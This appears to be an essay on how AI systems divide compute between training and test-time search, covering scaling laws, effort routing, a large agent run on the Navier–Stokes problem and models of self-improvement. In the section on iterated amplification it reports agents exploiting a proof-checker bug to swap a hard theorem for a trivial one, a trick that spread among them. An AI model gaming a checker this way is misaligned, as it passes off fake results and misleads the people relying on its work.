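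Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this to design a remedy. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, ran ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. Averaged over five models, this method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

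This result shows that reinforcement learning may need very little help to extend what a model can do, but not that it can do so without help, because the teacher supplied something new. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence for learning without a teacher, although its models had only 100 million parameters and its problems all followed one pattern.

The findings are compatible. Reinforcement learning builds on successes that the model can already reach by sampling, and if it makes them frequent, they can become steps toward problems that were previously out of reach. Whether training then extends the model's abilities depends on a continued supply of problems at the edge of what it can solve. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. Sun and colleagues note that in one 2025 study, longer reinforcement learning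 did produce solutions that the base model had not found in many attempts.

Even the more skeptical reading matters for the balance between training and search, because a model that reliably solves what it used to solve one time in ten needs far fewer samples on every later question. There is also much that training has not yet absorbed from search. Yue and colleagues tested six reinforcement learning methods, and with each one, the trained model's success rate with one attempt was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's with 256 attempts.

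### One scaling law for training and sampling

If developers know that users will sample a model many times, they may want to train a different model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, using 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They tested the models on eight simple tasks, such as completing a passage or answering a science question.

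Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of tokens of training text and k the number of samples per question. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and sampling takes about 2 × N × k operations per token of the answer. Roberts and colleagues fitted the model's error, measured as the negative logarithm of its chance of success within k samples, with

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

E is the error that remains however much compute the developers use, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first three terms come from the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022, which implies that a developer with fixed training compute should train on roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. The last term adds the benefit of repeated sampling.

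They then fixed separate compute budgets for training and for answering. Under these budgets, a model half the size can be trained on twice as much text and sampled twice as many times per question. At the Chinchilla optimum, making the model slightly smaller allows more samples and hardly changes the quality of a single answer, because the gain from more text almost exactly cancels the loss from having fewer parameters. The best model is therefore always somewhat smaller than the Chinchilla optimum, and in their fits it was far smaller.

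The table compares the best model of each kind at predicting the last word of a passage. Both used the same compute in training and the same compute to answer. Those budgets determine the amounts of text and numbers of samples.

| | Standard training | Smaller model, trained longer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 455 million | 37 million |
| Training text | 9 billion tokens | 115 billion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter | about 20 | about 3,100 |
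| Samples per question | 2 | 27 |
| At least one correct | 27.3% | 49.9% |

Smaller models trained for longer did better than standard models on all eight tasks. They also did better on the three tasks for which the researchers trained the models further on example questions, though sometimes by a smaller margin. On one set of science questions, the best small model scored 66.8 percent and the best standard model scored 57.6 percent.

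Companies already train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model needs less compute for every answer. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, or almost 290 per parameter. Repeated sampling gives companies more reason to do this, since the model generates many answers to each question.

The results depend on a perfect checker, since a question counts as solved if any sample is right. Without one, 27 guesses at a missing word would help little. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the experiment covers only parallel samples. A small model might gain less from a long chain of reasoning. Because the budgets for training and answering were separate, the study doesn't settle how to divide one total between them. It shows that the amount of search an agent will do affects which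 policy it should learn, even when the compute for training stays the same.

### Where extra thinking stops helping

More written reasoning can lower accuracy as well as raise it. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, analyzed a case simple enough for exact mathematics. A one-layer transformer sees a list of examples in which an output is a weighted sum of several inputs, and it has to work out the weights. In training it answers immediately. Afterwards it can take k steps, each of which corrects the estimate from the step before. Leaving out a constant, the error is at most about

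(1 + n/(1 + H))^(−2k)

where n is the number of examples in each training prompt and H measures how hard the task is. Training and thinking can replace each other here. With H at 9, a model trained on 10 examples per prompt that takes four steps has the same bound, 1/256, as one trained on 30 examples that takes two.

But this assumes that the training data covered what the task requires, because the model learns from that data how large a correction to make. If one input has three times the variance in the new task that it had in training, each correction will be about three times too large. An error of 1 then becomes −2, then 4, then −8, so ten steps do more damage than one. Javanmard and colleagues interpret each direction in the data, such as this input, as a skill, and conclude that extra thinking can do harm when the training data contained too little of a skill that the task needs.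 Their experiments with a larger GPT-2-style network agreed with the theory, though reasoning in ordinary language is much less regular than this.

Scoring errors also limit how much extra search helps. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes the same problem in beam search that Gao and colleagues found with best-of-n. Beam search can pick overrated candidates at every step, so a wider beam can make the final answer worse. Extra search is safest where a reliable checker exists, as in programming and formal mathematics, where reinforcement learning also has the clearest signal.

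### Effort settings, routing and adaptive thinking

Companies that sell reasoning models have to set this balance for millions of questions a day, and one solution is to let developers choose it. When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, developers could set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following month, could either answer immediately or reason first, up to a token limit that the developer chose.

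Some systems choose between quick answers and longer reasoning instead of leaving the choice to the user. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that sent each ChatGPT question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on factors such as the question's complexity and whether the user had asked for careful thought. Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, letting the model decide for each request whether to reason at length. Developers can still set a general effort level that makes the model more or less likely to do so.

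A rough calculation shows why companies want this. Suppose a quick answer uses 1 unit of compute, reasoning uses 20, and reasoning improves the result for one question in ten. Reasoning about every question would use 20 units per question. A perfect router would give equally good answers with an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 units. A router that also sent a tenth of the easy questions to the reasoning model would still average only 4.6. Missing hard questions would be worse, because users would get wrong answers. Javanmard and colleagues cite evidence that models make both kinds of mistake, writing too much about simple problems and too little about hard ones.

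These controls fit Russell and Wefald's account of the value of a computation. An effort setting changes how heavily the system weighs time and compute against a better answer, while a router or an adaptive model estimates whether more thought would improve the answer. The existence of these controls is good evidence that no single amount of thinking suits every question, but poor evidence about the best amount, because a company also has to consider its processors, prices and how long customers will wait.

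### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest reported search by language models so far addressed a single question, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution on September 8, 2026. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a team of agents found the proof.

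The researchers divided the agents into groups and asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to disprove it. Agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. After some time, the researchers used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

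The solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had run the whole time, their combined work would equal about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to write a version of the proof that a computer could check.

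OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. The agents ran on an unreleased model, so the real cost could be quite different.

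No policy could have already learned this answer, because nobody had found it. But the run doesn't show that search alone produced it. OpenAI started the project because its new model had done far better than earlier ones in tests, and it switched the agents to a further trained version partway through. It hasn't published results for the same model with 100 agents, or for an older model with 10,000, so we can't tell how much extra search would make up for a weaker model. The agents also had access to published mathematics, and OpenAI began after hearing rumors of a breakthrough by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI followed a direction it learned about from their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released.

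People also made some of the most important decisions about where to search. The researchers had given the agents several easier problems, including a related one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, less than a hundredth of the agent time that Navier–Stokes could have taken. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution to start from.

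## Whether self-improvement would move the balance or remove it

The people who ran the Navier–Stokes project decided how many agents to run, when to switch them to a better-trained model and which problem to give them. A system able to redesign itself could make such decisions on its own and invent new ways to train and search. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". A self-improving system might only shift compute between training and search, or it might arrive at a design that no longer requires balancing the two.

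### Finite compute and unfamiliar problems

The argument that the choice would remain starts from the premises that a system that redesigns itself still has finite compute and still meets problems it has not prepared for. If both are true, the system still has to divide its compute between preparing for problems and working on the one it faces.

The premise about finite compute is hard to dispute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists physical limits on the speed of computation, the energy it needs and the information a region of space can hold. By its estimate, "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A decade of such growth would multiply it by 10 billion. Shannon's machine, which needed more than 10⁹⁰ years to work through every line of a chess game, would still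 need more than 10⁸⁰ years.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) defends the premise about unfamiliar problems by arguing that even AI systems that fully automate AI research will lack practice at most other work. People have written plenty about running a company or negotiating a treaty, but there is little record of the steps they took. Some of the information these systems would need doesn't exist yet, because buyers reveal what they want only when someone offers them a product.

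But Reed's examples also show a gap in the argument. If nobody knows what buyers want, a system gains nothing by comparing a million product designs in its world model. It would do better to sell a reasonable design and learn from the result. More thinking helps only where the system can already tell a better answer from a worse one, as it can with a proof or a chess position. The argument therefore needs a third premise, that both more training and more search would still improve the system's answers.

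### Better algorithms and the space of possible minds

Yudkowsky has long warned against claims about all possible minds. People share one brain design, so they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Even the minds that could be described in a trillion bits number about 2 to the power of a trillion, and a single exception among them would make a general claim false. Someone who has seen only animal brains and programs written by people has a poor basis for saying what every agent needs.

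The number of possible minds matters less when a claim follows from something they all share, such as being unable to compute more than their hardware allows. They also all do some computing before a question arrives and some after, though either amount may be zero, so a definition based on timing applies to all of them. These shared features don't support the claim that every advanced mind contains a policy network and a tree search.

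In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expects a self-improving AI to gain more from better algorithms than from larger or faster hardware. In computer chess, a modern program on a ten-year-old computer does better than a ten-year-old program on a modern one. New algorithms could also make old measurements useless, and Yudkowsky argues that trends measured while people do the research may fail once AIs do it. Jones's rate of exchange is one such trend. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the US central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the trade-off changed.

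The same paper gives a good reason to expect some balance. Yudkowsky notes that a rational agent invests so that one more unit of a resource brings the same return in every use, because otherwise the agent would gain by moving some of the resource. This condition determines the best balance for a chess engine or a route planner. New algorithms could make it impossible to predict where a self-improving system would settle, but the system would still have a reason to compare the returns.

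### A model of the best split

A simple model shows which improvements would change the balance. Let T be training compute, s the search compute per question, N the number of questions and B the total compute. Suppose that

performance = a × ln T + b × ln s, where T + N × s = B

Because of the logarithms, each doubling of training adds a fixed amount to performance, and so does each doubling of search. The constants a and b measure how large those gains are.

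One more unit of training adds a/T. One more unit of search, spread over all N questions, adds b/(N × s). At the best split these are equal, so T/(N × s) = a/b, and

training's share of the total = a / (a + b)

The result does not depend on B or N. At Jones's rate, using ten times as much compute for training lets the system use a fifteenth as much for search, so a/b is ln 15 / ln 10, or about 1.18, and training's share is 54 percent. This matches the earlier rule for reaching a fixed level of performance with the least compute. With 100 units of compute and ten questions, the system should use 54 units for training and 4.6 to search on each question. With a thousand times as much compute, it should multiply both amounts by a thousand.

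Many algorithmic improvements would not change the best split between training and search either. Suppose a redesign lets each training operation do the work of ten old ones. The training term a × ln T becomes a × ln(10T), which equals a × ln T + a × ln 10. Performance rises by a fixed amount, but the best split stays the same. A redesign moves the balance only if it changes how much performance improves with each further doubling of compute.

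| Effect of the redesign | Best share for training |
|---|---|
| Training or search becomes ten times as efficient | 54% |
| Each doubling of training gains twice as much | 70% |
| Each doubling of search gains twice as much | 37% |
| Each doubling of training gains ten times as much | 92% |
| More search gains nothing | 100% |

Only the last row removes the choice. The system also loses little if it is slow to adjust. If each doubling of training yielded twice the gain and the system still put 54 percent of its compute into training, it would need only about 6 percent more compute to match the performance of the new best split.

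The dispute over an intelligence explosion is partly about whether returns are logarithmic. In the scenario Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", an AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself gets back only log(w), so its progress soon stalls. Yudkowsky doubts this, because the evolution of human intelligence didn't require exponentially larger brains. But the best split doesn't depend on who is right. If performance were Tᵃ × sᵇ, extra compute would be far more valuable, but performance would still be largest where its logarithm, a × ln T + b × ln s, is largest.

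### Where the model fails

The model's conclusion is partly built into its formula. As s approaches zero, ln s falls without limit, so a system with no search would perform infinitely badly, but real policies give usable answers in a single forward pass. The formula can allow for this if every question first gets a quick answer that uses one unit of compute and s counts only the search beyond that. Performance is then a × ln T + b × ln(1 + s), and B is the compute left after the quick answers. The table uses Jones's rate again.

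| Compute left per question (B/N) | Best share for search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 100 | 45% |

A system with little compute for each question should now rely on its policy alone and do no search. As its compute grows, search takes a larger share, up to a limit of 46 percent. More compute therefore moves the balance when the system starts with very little.

Very large amounts of compute can move the balance the other way, toward training. Genewein and colleagues report that when today's models get more compute per answer, their performance levels off fairly soon. Suppose search stops helping after 1,000 units per question and the system faces a million questions. Search can then productively use at most a billion units. If the system has a trillion, it should put at least 99.9 percent into training or leave some compute unused. Developers have raised the point at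 which search stops helping before. Forethought notes that OpenAI's o3 could productively use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

The model also treats training and search as separate, though each affects the other. A larger network needs more compute for every word it generates. Forethought points out that developers who use ten times as much training compute usually make the network about three times as large, so the same decision-time compute produces only about a third as much written reasoning. Training can also increase b, as it did when reinforcement learning trained models to use long chains of reasoning. If a unit of training could always replace the same amount of search, the best choice would be to put all the compute into one of them.

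Redesign also uses compute. Suppose a system spends compute R on improving its own design, and this adds r × ln R to performance. The best split between training and search is still 54 to 46, but redesign counts as preparation because it happens before the questions arrive. Preparation then takes (a + r)/(a + b + r) of the total compute, which is 63 percent if r is half of b. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* uses a similar formula for an AI that divides its effort between buying hardware and improving its software.

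### What developers spend

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Epoch AI compared this with the compute used for training. Large models then trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. A training run therefore took as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens, close to a year's output.

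Epoch AI's explanation is that developers can save compute whenever the two amounts are far apart. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for answering questions. If using ten times as much for training lets it use a tenth as much for answering questions, it can switch to 10 units of each and get the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. In the model, the best amounts differ by more than a factor of ten only if a is more than ten times b or less than a tenth of b.

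Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's 2023 estimates, which Epoch AI cites, are well inside that range. For tree search, up to 40 times as much training could replace about 40 times as much search, so training's best share would be 50 percent. For repeated sampling with an easy way to check answers, 1,000 times as much training could replace up to a million times as much sampling, so training's best share would be 67 percent.

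OpenAI's figures support the theory only weakly because they are rough, come from one company, and leave out the compute it used for experiments. According to another Epoch AI analysis, compute for training and compute for answering can often be traded for each other over only a few orders of magnitude. A system that kept redesigning itself could soon leave the range that anyone has measured, which would make the theory's predictions about it less reliable.

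### What a system could change about itself

Improvements to the policy mostly favor preparation. Genewein and colleagues distinguish changes to an AI's design from what they call "memetic" improvement, in which an AI produces proofs, tools or notes that save effort later. An AI can share these with all its copies, and developers can train the next model on them. A search done for one question then becomes preparation for millions. Copies also share the compute spent on training, but each needs its own compute to search.

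Better search methods could lead a system to search more. Yudkowsky makes a related argument about brains, based on the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on lighting. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy and is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If better brain algorithms had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less tissue, brains would have shrunk. They grew, so the improvements probably made additional tissue more useful. In the model, a better search method increases the share for search if it increases b. If it only makes each operation more efficient, the share stays the same and the system gets more out of it.

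Yet improvements in search often come from preparation. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding compute to brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess. The large gains came from learned value estimates and other ways to narrow the search.

Hardware could favor either side. More memory makes room for larger policies and tables, while faster processors help with long chains of sequential steps. If new chips halved the energy each search operation needs, search would still get 46 percent of the energy in the model, but it could run twice as many operations. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

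A system may also prefer whatever brings returns soonest. Yudkowsky notes that an investment returning a hundredfold in a year is much worse than one returning 0.1 percent an hour, if the system can keep reinvesting the gains. The hourly return would compound to more than 6,000-fold in a year. This preference favors rewriting code over waiting for new chips, and could favor search over a long training run.

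Better metareasoning makes search more effective without moving the balance. Suppose search helps with only one question in ten. The search term in the model becomes 0.1 × b × ln s, and the best share for training rises to 92 percent. A system that can't recognize these hard questions has to spread its search over every question. One that can recognize them uses the same share of its compute for search but gives each hard question ten times as much. If further training then makes some of the hard questions easy, the balance does move toward training.

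### Iterated amplification and distillation

One form of self-improvement alternates between search and training. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2017 as a way to train capable systems while keeping them aligned with what people want. It is now usually called iterated amplification and distillation, and has the same structure as AlphaZero's training loop. Amplification calls a fast model many times on each question, either in a tree search or to solve parts of the question separately. Distillation trains the next fast model on the resulting answers.

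Self-improvement can end with an agent that still plays far better with search than without it, as happened with AlphaGo Zero. After 40 days and 29 million games, its network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of what the network and search would do together, but search still added 2,130 rating points. Improvement stopped because the network couldn't learn any more of what search found, even though search was still finding better moves. A larger network might have learned more.

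Forethought suggests that developers could do the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, training a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and then letting the new model reason at length. It warns that the improvement might level off quickly or require a much larger network at each round. Earlier attempts at distillation worked much better for multiplication than for word problems, so progress would probably be uneven across subjects.

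The process also needs a reliable way to tell whether the amplified answers are better. The rules of Go determine who won, but many tasks have no equally clear test. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove theorems for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, though some protested and organized a boycott. A model trained on those "proofs" would learn the trick instead of the mathematics. Automatic graders can also be unreliable in ordinary software work. According to Reed, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that these graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test.

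### Solved games and exact algorithms

For some problems, the choice between training and search disappears. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The team computed exact results for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions.

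Even this program does some search. Storing the whole proof would have taken tens of terabytes, so the team stored only the upper part. When a line of play goes beyond that part, the program searches for about two minutes to rebuild the rest. With enough storage it could look up every move, and neither more training nor more search would improve its play.

A fast exact algorithm can have the same effect with almost no storage. To find out whether a 100-digit number is prime, a program could search for a divisor among up to 10⁵⁰ candidates. Modern tests take a fraction of a second and don't need to find a divisor. They still compute after the question is asked, but once they have the right answer, more computing gains nothing. A self-improving system could discover more such algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues list faster methods for multiplying matrices among AI's discoveries so far.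 But a theoretical advance doesn't always remove the need for balance in practice. For example, the 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 don't speed up any search that a real agent could run.

Escapes like these can accumulate, because a solved problem stays solved. Whether they ever cover everything a system does depends on how quickly it meets harder problems. Jones found that perfect play in Hex needed about seven times as much compute with each increase in board size. If compute grew tenfold a year and this pattern continued, a system could master the next board size about every ten months, but there would always be a larger board. In chess, each additional piece makes the endgame tables more than a hundred times larger. They take up about 160 gigabytes for six pieces and about 18 terabytes for seven. Genewein and colleagues expect that even a superintelligence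 won't play provably perfect chess, though it can play extremely well with far less computation.

Solving one problem can also lead to a harder one. Fast tests for primes made it practical to generate the large primes that some encryption uses. Breaking that encryption means finding the prime factors of a very large number, and no publicly known method does this quickly on an ordinary computer.

The frontier does not have to keep moving for every system. A machine built only to play checkers would have nothing left to improve once it had stored the whole proof. A system has no such end point if its users keep bringing it new problems or its rivals keep improving. It might answer nearly all its questions with tables and exact algorithms and still use most of its compute on the rest.

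### How recognizable a successor would be

If a successor does divide its compute between training and search, someone who measured the split would learn very little about what kind of system it is. There are 101 possible splits in whole percentages, so the measurement provides at most about 7 bits of information. If the design takes a trillion bits to describe, that leaves almost all of it undetermined.

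Genewein and colleagues imagine two forms a society of advanced AIs might take. One is a huge group of nearly identical copies that constantly share what they learn. The other is a market of specialized systems that compete and trade. Both could put 54 percent of their compute into training and still differ in their goals, in how they represent the world, and in whether it makes sense to call each one a single agent.

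Genewein and colleagues also describe a more familiar possibility. In theory, training a large network to predict ever more varied data could bring it closer to the predictor inside AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, and developers could then add explicit planning. The result would broadly resemble the mainly amortized hybrid that Millidge expects. But Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that the predictor could in principle take over most of AIXI's task, and they leave open how much trained models already plan internally. They think the effects of a completely new kind of design are nearly impossible to predict.

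Knowing the successor's split between intuition and search would still help people predict how much worse it would do under time pressure, but not whether they could give it a new goal.
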